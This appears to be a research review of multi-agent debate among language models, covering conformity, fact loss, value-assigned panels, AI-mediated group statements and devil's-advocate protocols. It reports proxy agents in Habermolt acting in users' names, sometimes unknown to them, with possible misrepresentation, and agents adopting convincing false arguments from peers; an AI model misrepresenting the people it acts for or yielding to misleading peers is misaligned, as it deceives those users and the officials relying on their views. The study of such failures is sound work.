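Teams usually consisted of three agents on models of different strength, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each agent first proposed a full solution. The team then discussed one player at a time, and after each discussion every agent could revise its answer about that player's role. On puzzles with four players, the majority's solution was right 17.3% of the time before the debate and 69.3% after it. With eight players, that share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%.

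The agents' individual scores suggest that this happened because a strong agent's solution spread through the team. On the four-player puzzles, the average agent was right 35.3% of the time at the start, twice as often as the majority. This would be expected if a single strong agent often had the solution but the others outvoted it. By the end, the average agent was right 77.1% of the time.

Wu and colleagues did not have agents rework the puzzles alone, however, so some of the gain may come from self-revision. That effect can be large. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from 25.6% for a single answer to 61.0% when ten agents revised alone and voted. Wu and colleagues also let a supervising model, such as GPT-5, break ties, which may have contributed something the debaters could not.

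Even on these puzzles, a wrong majority was hard to shift. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that started a round in a wrong majority ended it with the right answer in 34.4% of cases, while agents using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6%. Such corrections were rare, but they contributed more to a team's final accuracy than any other kind of change. Other things being equal, teams that began without a clear majority ended with more correct roles, although they agreed less along the way. A protocol that stopped as soon as most agents agreed would have prevented many of the corrections.

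Hao and colleagues' experiment gives evidence about when correct answers spread. They selected agents that had started out wrong and showed them four peers' answers without reasoning, varying how many were correct.

| Correct peers out of four | Agents right afterwards |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

When agents shared only their answers, a lone correct peer had little influence against three that agreed on a wrong answer. In the ordinary debates, sharing reasoning did not protect agents that were alone in being correct. Among agents that had kept a correct answer when reconsidering alone, but whose answer no peer shared, 95.9% adopted a wrong answer after reading the others' reasoning, compared with 68.4% without the reasoning.

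Plausible mistakes can also spread. In a test on 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to give in, it accepted a wrong answer from one peer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87.0% when the answer came with a convincing but false argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were more resistant, but the false argument increased their errors too. On an exam question about law or biology, an agent often can't check an argument the way it can check Rachel's statement against Violet's, so it has to judge by how convincing the argument sounds.

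Agents were still more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one. After allowing for how many peers supported each agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that wrong agents adopted a correct peer's answer 40.4% of the time, while right agents adopted a wrong peer's answer 32.1% of the time. The first figure covers only wrong agents that had at least one correct peer. About half of the wrong agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone had no such peer, so they could agree with the group only on a wrong answer.

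### The same answer for different reasons

Agents can give the same answer but disagree about why it is right. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, illustrate this with atropine, a drug doctors use to treat a dangerously slow heartbeat. Three agents could all recommend it while giving three incompatible accounts of how it works. A doctor who saw only the unanimous recommendation would not know that at least two of the explanations were false, and might rely on one of them when treating the next patient.

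To measure the problem, Wang and Yang ran three agents on Qwen 2.5 72B through one round of debate on two sets of about 500 medical questions. They compared the reasoning of agents that shared the majority's answer, using one program to find contradictions between their steps and another to score how similar the steps were in meaning. On MedThink-Bench, the set with more answer options, the rate of contradictions fell from 14.4% to 5.4%, but the reasoning also became less similar, with the score falling from 0.801 to 0.769, and the agents covered fewer of the points that medical experts had listed. Accuracy did not change.

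Wang and Yang attribute the loss of similarity to agents dropping claims that others dispute without adopting a shared account in their place. Some agents state the majority's answer without giving any reasoning. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, the loss was negligible.

The fall in contradictions is less certain than the fall in similarity. After debate, no answer had a majority on about 14% of the MedThink-Bench questions, compared with 5.6% before. Wang and Yang left those questions out. Counting every omitted question as a complete contradiction would make contradictions more common after debate than among agents that never spoke to each other.

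Low similarity between agents' reasoning is not always a bad sign. A patient can be more confident in a diagnosis if one doctor reaches it from a blood test and another from a scan than if both read the same scan. Among the 50 correct MedQA answers with the least similar reasoning, 23 involved different but compatible arguments and only two involved contradictory premises. In 11, an agent had joined the majority without giving any reasoning steps. A useful check on a panel would therefore flag incompatible or missing reasons rather than all differences.

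Wang and Yang also tested a protocol in which each agent had to name the medical fact behind every claim and say whether it agreed with particular claims by others. The agents' reasoning became much more similar, but accuracy on both sets of questions was 2.4 points lower than in ordinary debate, a difference that could be due to chance. Shared reasons may make an answer easier to audit, but this experiment gives no evidence that they make it more likely to be correct.

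Agents' own reports of agreement are even less informative. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had panels of two or three agents discuss 50 opinion questions, using newer models that included three versions of GPT-5.6. These questions have no answer key, so the results concern what "I agree" means rather than correctness. When told to look for common ground, agents reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the panel. When told to test each position hard, they reported strong agreement in 9.5% to 19.3% of replies.

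The agents rarely changed their choices, finishing with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. When Qian privately told one agent to oppose the other, the agent that received the objection changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. If a debate ends when agents report agreement, the tone the designer asked for could therefore shorten or prolong it without changing the answers.

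### What these benchmarks cannot show

Most of these experiments used models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and it is hard to guess how newer ones would change the results. Stronger models escaped wrong majorities more often in Wu and colleagues' puzzles, which suggests that debate may work better as models improve. But they may also have less to discuss. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of 4,900 questions, while GPT-4o's panel disagreed on 1,048 of the same questions. If all five copies make the same mistake, a protocol that starts a debate only after a disagreement will never examine it.

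The multiple-choice format makes agreement easier to reach and less meaningful. Agents that have made different mistakes can still pick the same letter. An agent also knows that one of the listed options is right, which it would not know when debugging a program or diagnosing an illness. In tasks with open answers, wrong answers tend to differ, so agreement on one answer is less likely to be a coincidence, though it could still come from a shared bias.

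Identical agents given the same question also have little to tell each other. One can point out a step that another overlooked but is unlikely to add a new fact. Debate can help more when agents hold different documents or can run different tests, as with the clues in Mansuri and colleagues' hiring task. Poor results for ten copies of a small model are therefore a good reason not to use that arrangement, but weak evidence against a discussion between an agent that has read the patient's records and one that has searched the medical literature.

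The benchmarks' scoring favours protocols that return a single answer. A doctor could treat a split first vote as a reason to order another test, but a protocol earns no points for reporting the split. A wrong answer given with a warning scores the same as one that five agents confidently endorsed.

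## Experiments on contested questions

Nobody can mark a recommendation about the shopping street right or wrong, so researchers who study contested questions have to score something other than correctness. They have mainly used five kinds of measure, and a discussion can do well on any one of them and still be of little use to the council.

| What researchers measure | What a good score can hide |
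|---|---|
| How widely the final choices are spread | The differences may come from chance or from the models' habits, not from values |
| How many relevant facts the final messages contain | The facts may not have influenced anyone's choice |
| Whether participants' choices fit their stated reasons | Participants who all think alike score perfectly |
| Whether people endorse the group's statement | The statement may be too vague to act on |
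| Whether speakers are respectful and give reasons | Nobody may have taken in anyone else's reasons |

### One model or seven

In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) tested whether agents assigned different values would choose different policies. One question was how child-welfare services should balance keeping families together against keeping children safe. The other was whether cities should address unaffordable housing through rent control, looser building rules or tax-funded public housing.

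Each of the 120 deliberations began with a debate in which three agents each argued for one option, criticised the other two and answered criticism. Seven more agents then read the whole debate and ranked the three options without seeing each other's rankings. Each of the seven had instructions to judge by a different value, such as security, efficiency or simplicity. In 25 deliberations per question, every agent ran on the same small model, Mistral-7B. In the other 35 per question, each of the seven ranking agents ran on a different model, and the debaters used three of those models.

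Sela measured agreement by first-choice concentration. If *v* is the number of first-choice votes for the most popular option, *N* the number of voters and *K* the number of options, then

concentration = (*v* − *N*/*K*)/(*N* − *N*/*K*)

The measure is 0% when the votes split evenly, with *N*/*K* for each option, and 100% when they are unanimous. Seven votes cannot split evenly among three options, so the lowest possible value here is 14.3%, when the leading option has three votes. Sela's printed formula rounds *N*/*K* down, but the paper's values fit only the unrounded version.

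| Question | One model for all | Seven different models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% (5.6 votes of 7) | 46.1% (4.5 votes of 7) |
| Housing | 46.0% (4.5 votes of 7) | 22.9% (3.4 votes of 7) |

The leading option therefore lost about one vote in each panel. On housing, this changed which option won most often. Public housing won 23 of the 25 deliberations that used only Mistral-7B. With seven models, rent control won 15 of 35, public housing 12 and looser building rules three, and five ended in ties. On child welfare, intensive support for families won every deliberation with one model and 32 of 35 with seven.

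The experiment covered only two questions and used models with seven to nine billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. Sela did not test whether one much stronger model could have played all seven roles just as well. Three of the seven agents had the same value, security, so the panel was less varied than its size suggests.

### Dissent or differences between models

A low concentration score does not show that the agents had reasons for disagreeing. Seven agents picking options at random would score 28.8% on average. The seven-model panel scored 22.9% on housing, so its votes were spread more evenly than random votes would be on average.

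The votes did follow a pattern, however. Across the 35 housing runs, the agent that judged by practicality chose public housing 91% of the time, while the agents that judged by efficiency and by willingness to take risks each chose looser building rules 74% of the time. It is unclear what made these positions stable, because Sela kept each role on the same model throughout. The efficiency agent may have favoured looser rules because of its value, or because DeepSeek-R1-8B would have favoured them under any instructions.

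The three security agents had the same value but ran on different models, so comparing them offers a partial check on the model's influence. On child welfare, the Gemma2-9B agent consistently voted for established methods, while the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B agent often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela takes this as evidence that mixing models produces more varied behaviour. It is also a reason for caution, because differences between models are of little use in a council meant to show what follows from valuing security.

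Sela also looked at pairs of values that ought to conflict, such as security and risk-taking. When two agents with such values considered the same question, only 34.3% of cases produced a conflict worth reporting to a council, counted as a disagreement in which both agents argued faithfully from their values.

A better test would assign every value to every model in turn. If the efficiency agent prefers looser building rules whichever model it runs on, the disagreement comes from the value, and the council should hear about it. If DeepSeek still prefers them when it is given a different value, the preference comes from the model.

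### Weighting agents by how well they argue

Sela used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether agents argued in line with their values. The model read each agent's reasoning and a definition of the agent's value, but not the agent's ranking, and gave a score from 0 to 1. The program then multiplied the agent's votes by that score, so the votes of agents that strayed from their values counted for less.

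On child welfare, the weighting reduced concentration further, from 46.1% to 40.8%. On housing, concentration rose from 22.9% to 26.6%, although Sela's test was designed to detect a fall, so it could not confirm the rise.

The difference depended on which agents scored well. On housing, the efficiency agent averaged 0.95 and the risk-taking agent 0.86, and both usually favoured looser building rules. The practicality agent (0.63) mostly chose public housing, and the simplicity agent (0.61) most often chose rent control. If each of these four votes for its usual favourite, looser rules get half the votes before weighting and 59% after. On child welfare, the low-scoring agents were mostly in the majority, so reducing their weight gave the dissenters a larger share of the vote.

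Any protocol that weights agents by quality can have this effect if the agents representing some values run on weaker models. The residents who care most about simplicity would lose influence, through no fault of their own, because their agent argues badly. The scores may also reward vocabulary, since an agent that judges by security can easily sound faithful when defending an option described as stable and proven. Weighting changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs. Sela recommends reporting both results and treating a difference between them as a warning that the agents represent some values less faithfully than others.

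Sela kept the seven agents apart because earlier designs had failed. When agents read summaries of each other's criticisms, they tended to switch to whichever option nobody had criticised. Even a single relevant objection could make a small model abandon its position, while agents that only reread their own reasoning changed no votes in ten runs. The main results therefore describe agents that read a debate and then voted, so the experiment does not show how much of their dissent would have survived discussion with each other.

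### Facts that drop out

Wan and colleagues let agents with opposing views reply to each other, and tracked the facts as well as the positions. Their 710 ethical cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and their 1,044 news cases from articles on disputed public issues. In one ethical case, someone whose boyfriend has not renewed his passport asks whether it would be wrong to say nothing more and let him miss their holiday.

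GPT-5 broke each background text into short factual statements, about 12 per ethical case and 16 per news case. It marked about eight in each case as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change how someone judged the issue. It then sorted the facts into four overlapping, incomplete sets. Each agent received one set and a yes-or-no position, and wrote an opening post that was supposed to mention every fact in its set. Three rounds of replies followed. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts the new posts contained.

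By the third round, the share of critical facts that had disappeared from every agent's post ranged from 21.7% for Qwen 3.5 on ethical cases to about 72% for GPT-4.1 on news cases in which each agent read only a few of the other agents' posts. Gemini 3 fell in between.

The researchers scored each round's posts separately, so these losses include facts that agents stated early and did not repeat. If an agent mentions the cost of the holiday only in its opening post, the cost counts as lost even though it is still in the transcript. Someone who read the whole discussion would have found nearly every fact in the opening posts.

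To measure how many facts agents lose by rewriting alone, Wan and colleagues had them revise their own posts for three rounds without reading anyone else's. On news cases, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2 percentage points of its critical facts, compared with 67.8 points when all the agents read each other. Rewriting alone therefore accounts for less than a third of the loss. Limited space may explain some of the rest, because the prompt asked for one paragraph, and an agent that answers others has less room for its own facts. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 also wrote much shorter summaries than the other two models.

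The agents, though, could permanently lose a fact if none of them repeated it. The published prompt for each reply contains the agent's previous post and the posts it receives from others, but not its original list of facts. If every post in a round left out a fact, no agent could read it in the next round, even though the agents were instructed to keep known facts. Including the opening posts or a shared list of evidence in every prompt might prevent much of this loss. Wan and colleagues suggested such a list but did not test one.

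They also report much larger losses for individual agents, between 60.5 and 84.8 points, but that score falls both when an agent forgets its own facts and when it adds new ones. The score is the number of assigned facts the agent still mentions, divided by the number of distinct facts that were assigned to it or appear in its post. An agent that kept its five facts and added five from others would score 50%, as though it had lost half.

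Even so, GPT-5 judged that without the missing facts, the final posts taken together would give a significantly misleading picture in 64.5% of ethical cases and 58.4% of news cases. This judgement is uncertain, since human annotators matched GPT-5's choice of critical facts only about 77% of the time.

When the researchers told agents to be stubborn, the agents' positions stayed much more varied, but the agents kept hardly any more facts. A council could therefore receive two firmly opposed recommendations that both omit the delivery figures.

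Mixing model families did not clearly help either. On news cases, a panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts. A panel of three GPT versions kept 35.7%, but panels of only Gemini 3 and only Qwen 3.5 kept 64.8% and 71.5% when all the agents read each other. The mixed panel's result was therefore close to the average of the three single-family results.

### Whether choices fit reasons

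A panel might keep every fact and still fail to connect its facts with its choices. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, tested groups of agents with the Deliberative Reason Index, the survey-based measure of meta-consensus. For each pair of participants, the index uses two rank correlations, one between their ratings of the considerations and one between their rankings of the options. Each runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. The group's score is

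index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

Suppose three residents rank three concerns about the shopping street and three options for it. The shopkeeper ranks the shops first, then access, then clean air. Her first choice is to leave the street open, followed by closing it outside delivery hours, then closing it all day. The cyclist has the opposite order on both lists. The teacher ranks clean air first, then the shops, then access. His reasoning is therefore closer to the cyclist's, but at first he ranks the options as the shopkeeper does.

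| Pair | Similarity of concerns | Similarity of choices before | Similarity of choices after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopkeeper and cyclist | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shopkeeper and teacher | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cyclist and teacher | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Before the discussion, the gaps are 0, 1.5 and 1.5. Their average is 1, so the index is −1. The teacher then realises that an open street does little for clean air, and now prefers closing it outside delivery hours, with closing it all day as his second choice. All the gaps fall to 0 and the index rises to 1, although the shopkeeper and the cyclist still disagree about everything.

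If all three instead adopted the cyclist's ranking of the options without changing their concerns, the index would fall to about −1.67. Flechtner gives −1 as the minimum, but the formula can go lower. The index therefore penalises people who give in without changing their reasons. Its main weakness is that three copies of the cyclist would score a perfect 1 without discussing anything.

For that reason, Flechtner also measured how far apart the survey answers were, and used a program to score whether speakers justified their claims and treated each other with respect. The study covered 1,980 runs with five agents each, on twelve topics that citizens' assemblies had discussed. Two-thirds of the runs included a discussion, and the rest only repeated the survey. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares groups of people with agents whose prompt described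 the norms of good deliberation.

| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conduct of the discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Change in the index | +0.099 | +0.029 |
| Distance between answers at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance | −1.2 | +0.3 |

(The figures for conduct come from a European deliberative poll and, for the agents, include runs with a simpler prompt.)

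Agents and people conducted themselves almost alike, so conduct is a poor test of whether anyone's reasoning improved. The agents' gain on the index was less than a third of the human gain, and its margin of error included zero after adjusting for differences between topics. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle. Scores fell on Swiss health-care reform and on begging in Uppsala, where people's values conflict more sharply. With only twelve topics, this pattern is suggestive at best.

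The agents in Flechtner's study moved slightly apart, whereas Wan and colleagues saw positions converge. The starting points can explain much of this difference. Wan and colleagues gave their agents opposing positions, while Flechtner's agents had no assigned views and gave similar answers before deliberating. The design made them alike, since most groups consisted of five agents running the same model with the same prompt and with temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, set to zero. But groups that mixed model families reached a starting distance of only about 9.5, so the use of identical copies doesn't fully explain the similarity.

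In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave agents more varied views by sorting real participants' survey answers into five clusters per topic and writing a profile for each cluster. The starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve. Agents came to agree more about the considerations but no more about the options. People discussing the same topics had moved closer on both, and more on the options.

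The pilot only weakly supports Flechtner's broad conclusion that engineered diversity does not reproduce human deliberation. On one topic, clusters of one, two, two, ten and fourteen people each supplied one agent, so unusual views were heavily overrepresented. The agents' choices stayed the same, but this was to be expected because their profiles told them to adopt their viewpoint consistently in the survey and in the discussion.

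### Statements that people endorse

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, leaves the judgement to people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. People in the United Kingdom, in groups of up to five, wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted a set of possible group statements (for example, 32). Another model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.

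The program combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that always picks the statement that would beat every other head-to-head, if there is one. Participants ranked the leading drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used these to draft revised statements for a second ranking. The process took about 15 minutes per question. The researchers tested the system with different parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

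*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators, and that more than 56% preferred them. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Minority opinions influenced the first statements in proportion to the number of people who held them. They had more than proportional influence on the revised statements, perhaps because people who disliked the first version had more to say about it.

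This is good evidence that the system does not simply side with the majority. But Tessler and colleagues measured influence by comparing the text of the statements with the text of the opinions, which they call an imperfect measure because common ground often involves new ways of framing an issue. A statement can resemble the wheelchair user's opinion without containing the objection she cares about most. The system also produces a single statement, so an official who reads it does not learn which participants still disagreed or why.

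*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a more basic objection from Volpe (2025), who argues that optimising statements for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working out a position through communication. On this reading, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as the goal around which deliberation should be organised. This is close to Neblo's view that people should argue as though agreement were possible, which is a requirement for how people argue rather than for the final text.

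The design partly answers Volpe. Participants write their own opinions and can criticise a draft, and Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer could choose a voting rule that gives minorities more weight. These features make the statement fairer, but people in the experiment wrote only to the machine and never to each other. Tessler and colleagues accept that this may reduce trust and empathy, but add that people may speak more frankly when nobody is there to judge them.

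Flechtner objects that high rankings cannot show whether participants found common ground through reasoning or the model found wording that everyone could tolerate. The fall in division suggests that some people changed their minds but does not show why. The Deliberative Reason Index could help distinguish the two explanations, because people who merely accepted a convenient wording should show no better fit between their reasons and their choices.

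### Agents that represent people

Reading and criticising drafts still takes people's time. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent takes part in the user's place. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes and can then join discussions on its own, sometimes without the user knowing. In each discussion it writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a group statement and ranks the statements others have proposed. The website then picks one winning statement by the Schulze method.

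Agents that worked only from their notes wrote more uniform opinions than agents that had first interviewed the user about the topic. The average similarity between opinions in the same discussion was 0.745 without a topic interview and 0.649 with one, where 1 is the maximum score. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in a discussion began with the same phrase. More notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who complete one may hold more distinctive views anyway.

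Some users connected their own agents, which presumably ran on a wider range of models. These agents' opinions were just as alike, with a similarity of 0.747. The apparent conflict with Sela's result may arise because Sela counted votes among three fixed options and paired each model with a role that suited its vocabulary. Agents can vote differently while writing in much the same way, and models that weren't chosen for their differences may not differ much. In neither study can the variety of models replace asking people what they think.

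Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement on ten of the site's discussions. Statements that stayed close to views all the agents shared tended to be generic, while statements that named an actor, a method or a deadline lost some agents' support. The site's own method scored highest for representing the agents, but its statements averaged only about 2 out of 5 on whether a policymaker could act on them. A single model instructed to be specific scored about 3.4 on that scale.

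However, the scores for representation depend heavily on the judge. Two language models judged, without input from the users, whether each agent would prefer a given statement to a standard summary. One judge favoured the specific statements in 26% of clear comparisons and the other in 87%.

An agent's dissent is worth keeping if the person it represents would have dissented too. Low and colleagues cite a stricter standard, proposed by Jarrett and colleagues in 2025, which requires an agent to lead the group to the same outcome as the person would have. Checking this requires the person's own answers to at least a sample of questions.

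Habermolt lets users correct anything their agents write and sends them a weekly email about one action that may have misrepresented them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted opinions ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied with the opinions or may never have looked at them. When a user corrects an agent's notes, the change affects the agent's later opinions. Its old opinions still count in earlier discussions until the user finds and edits each one.

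## Devil's advocates among people and among AI agents

Some protocols create dissent even when no participant disagrees, by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view regardless of their own beliefs. Managers and psychologists studied devil's advocates in groups of people long before anyone gave the role to a language model.

### Appointed critics in groups of people

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a strategy case using one of three methods. Consensus groups discussed the case until they agreed on a recommendation. In devil's advocacy, half the group proposed a plan and the other half criticized it without offering an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also had to propose a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations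 than consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) explained the difference by comparing each group's work with that of its members. Groups using either conflict method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, whereas consensus groups did not. The conflict groups also had to settle on a joint recommendation, so these experiments support dissent during discussion but do not show that a group should leave its disagreement unresolved.

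The loss of satisfaction may depend on the setting. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) compared the same three methods in a business game and found that both students and experienced managers were most satisfied with dialectical inquiry, which also left their firms in the best long-term position.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summarised two decades of research as favouring both methods over such advice. Unchallenged advice is a weak baseline, because a group may already contain people who disagree with the expert.

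### Dissent that people mean

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an appointed devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted the others to think of more and better solutions than any of the advocates did.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested both real disagreement and appointed devil's advocates in one experiment with 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three whose members either all favoured the same option or were split, and had some groups of each kind use a devil's advocate. They then checked whether groups mainly sought information supporting the option they already preferred. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did, partly because it affected how confident the groups were.

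An experiment published in 2006 by Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues shows that sincere dissenters can help even when they are wrong. In it, 135 groups of three worked on a hidden-profile task, with the clues about four job candidates split among the members. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began divided found the best candidate more often, even if no member initially preferred that candidate, and more often still if one did. The divided groups discussed the clues more intensively and with less bias toward what everyone already knew.

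The evidence is less clear on how much disagreement a group needs. In the 2006 experiment, one dissenter helped a group as much as three different preferences did. *The dissemination of critical unshared information*, an earlier study of the same kind of task, found that groups did better when every member preferred a different candidate than when one member disagreed with the other two.

An appointed critic may still help a group that already disagrees. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups that began with different preferences and also used a devil's advocate were less prone to keep investing in a losing option.

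Role-played dissent may do less than sincere dissent. People who don't believe what they are arguing may argue less persuasively, and those who fear rejection by the group may hold back. Listeners can also dismiss the objections as part of the exercise. Sincere dissent is itself evidence, because it shows that someone who looked at the question came to a different conclusion. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommended a more demanding exercise in which people spend several days writing pages on why their own decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. She considered this close to sincere dissent, because people who take it seriously start to see the drawbacks for themselves.

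### Language models as critics of human groups

A language model can play devil's advocate without worrying about its standing in the group. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, in this role in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Groups of online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person first made a prediction alone and then saw one from a program called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case, and the majority of its members' final predictions became the group's decision.

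RiskComp's predictions were right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few earlier offences, whom the researchers had deliberately left out of its training data. A useful critic would therefore help the group reject bad advice without making it reject good advice. The researchers tried four versions of the critic, which challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the group's majority, and either asked questions only at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion.

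Critics that challenged the majority had no significant effect. The critic that challenged RiskComp and kept replying significantly improved the groups' judgement of when to follow the program, mainly on the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on. Participants who worked with this critic performed best but rated their own performance and their teamwork lowest. The students in 1986 had also liked the more helpful discussions less.

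Chiang and colleagues suggest that language models could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" without putting any group member at social risk. Using a model does remove that risk, but the researchers assigned the model its position, so its dissent was no more sincere than that of a human devil's advocate.

Later researchers have studied groups in which some members have more power than others. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) examines how a model acting as devil's advocate affects people's willingness to speak in such groups. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a system that presents a minority opinion a member actually holds as the system's own, to conceal whose it is. In a small group, the others may still guess who holds the opinion, and they may dismiss an objection more easily if it comes from a machine than from a colleague.

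### How strongly agents should disagree

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* was an early test of how much opposition between AI agents is useful. One GPT-3.5 agent answered first, and the instructions for a second began with the statement that it disagreed with that answer. Liang and colleagues also gave both agents one of four general instructions, ranging from reaching full consensus on every point to disagreeing on every point. The default instruction was only that they did not have to fully agree.

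Researchers tested how strongly to tell AI agents to disagree when they debate English translations of Chinese sentences containing ambiguous words. In one sentence, a verb that literally means "eat up" describes what an army does to an enemy division, so a good translation says "destroy". Some disagreement improved the translations. Agents told to disagree on every point did so 98.8% of the time, but they did not produce the best translations. The researchers suspect that such debates become more about winning than about finding the answer.

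The test questions favoured the opponent because they were written so that the intuitive answer is often wrong. GPT-3.5 alone answered only 26% of the 200 arithmetic and logic questions correctly, so an agent that objected to the first answer would usually be objecting to a wrong one. Debate raised accuracy to 37%, while asking the model to reflect on its own answer raised it only to 27.5%. The judge also sided with the opponent more often than with the first speaker, by 104 decisions to 87 when GPT-3.5 played every role and by 124 to 67 when GPT-4 did. The researchers think this preference contributed to the improvement, but it could do harm on easier questions.

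### Free-MAD

A designer can tell every agent to resist the majority instead of appointing one critic. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, combined such an instruction with a new way of choosing the answer. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper as *Free-MAD* in its Findings in July 2026.

Agents first answer alone and then read the others' answers and reasoning. The anti-conformity prompt includes a warning that some agents may be spreading wrong answers on purpose. Each agent has to explain its reasoning, identify specific errors in the others' reasoning and check whether it has made the same ones. It must not adopt an answer because most agents hold it, and if it can't tell whether the others are right, it has to keep its own. The agents are not devil's advocates, since they aren't told to oppose answers they find correct.

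The protocol then scores every answer the agents gave. An answer gets 20 points for each agent that gives it at the start. In each later round, it gains 20 points for each agent that keeps it and 30 for each that switches to it, and loses 25 for each that abandons it. The program divides these later points by the round number plus one, so they count for half in the first debate round and a third in the second. The answer with the highest total wins, and the program breaks ties at random.

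Cui and colleagues reason that agents told not to conform will change an answer only if they have found a better one, so they award more points for switching answers than for keeping the same one. But in the totals after one round of debate, the points for first answers outweigh this bonus.

| What one agent does | Points for its first answer | Points for its new answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps its answer | 20 + 10 = 30 | none |
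| Changes its answer | 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 | 15 |

Under the scoring rule, an agent that changes its mind favours its new answer over its old one by only 7.5 points, while an agent that held the new answer all along gives it 30. Suppose four of five agents begin with the correct total of 595 gems and one with 560, and two of the four then switch to 560. A final vote would choose 560 by three to two, but the scoring rule returns 595, by 75 points to 60. The rule also protects a wrong majority. If four agents begin with 560 and two of them switch to 595 after seeing a good proof, a final vote would choose 595, but the scoring rule would return 560.

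To separate the effects of the prompt and the scoring, the researchers tested all four combinations of two prompts and two decision rules.

| Prompt and decision rule | One round, eight benchmarks | Two rounds, six benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anti-conformity prompt, scoring | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| Ordinary prompt, scoring | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Anti-conformity prompt, majority vote | 55.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary prompt, majority vote | 54.1% | 62.7% |

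Scoring raised average accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the prompt and the number of rounds. The anti-conformity prompt changed it by between -0.2 and +3.0 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the program chose an answer rather than from the agents' resistance to the majority. Hao and colleagues likewise found no detectable gain from a prompt for independence. Most benchmarks had 80 questions, so the prompt's 1.25-point advantage under scoring after two rounds amounts to six questions out of 480.

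The gain from scoring may also depend on the panel. On most benchmarks, four agents ran on two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. Four agents often split two to two. A majority vote must then pick more or less at random, whereas the scores can favour the answer that agents held for longer. The four combinations do not include a simple vote on the agents' first answers, which would be an informative comparison because the scoring rule mostly rewards first answers after one round.

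The researchers also cut half the agents off from the others' messages. Accuracy under majority voting fell by as much as 20%, but Free-MAD stayed about as accurate and sometimes improved slightly. The researchers call this robustness against attack. The result also suggests that reading the other agents' messages contributed little to the scored answer.

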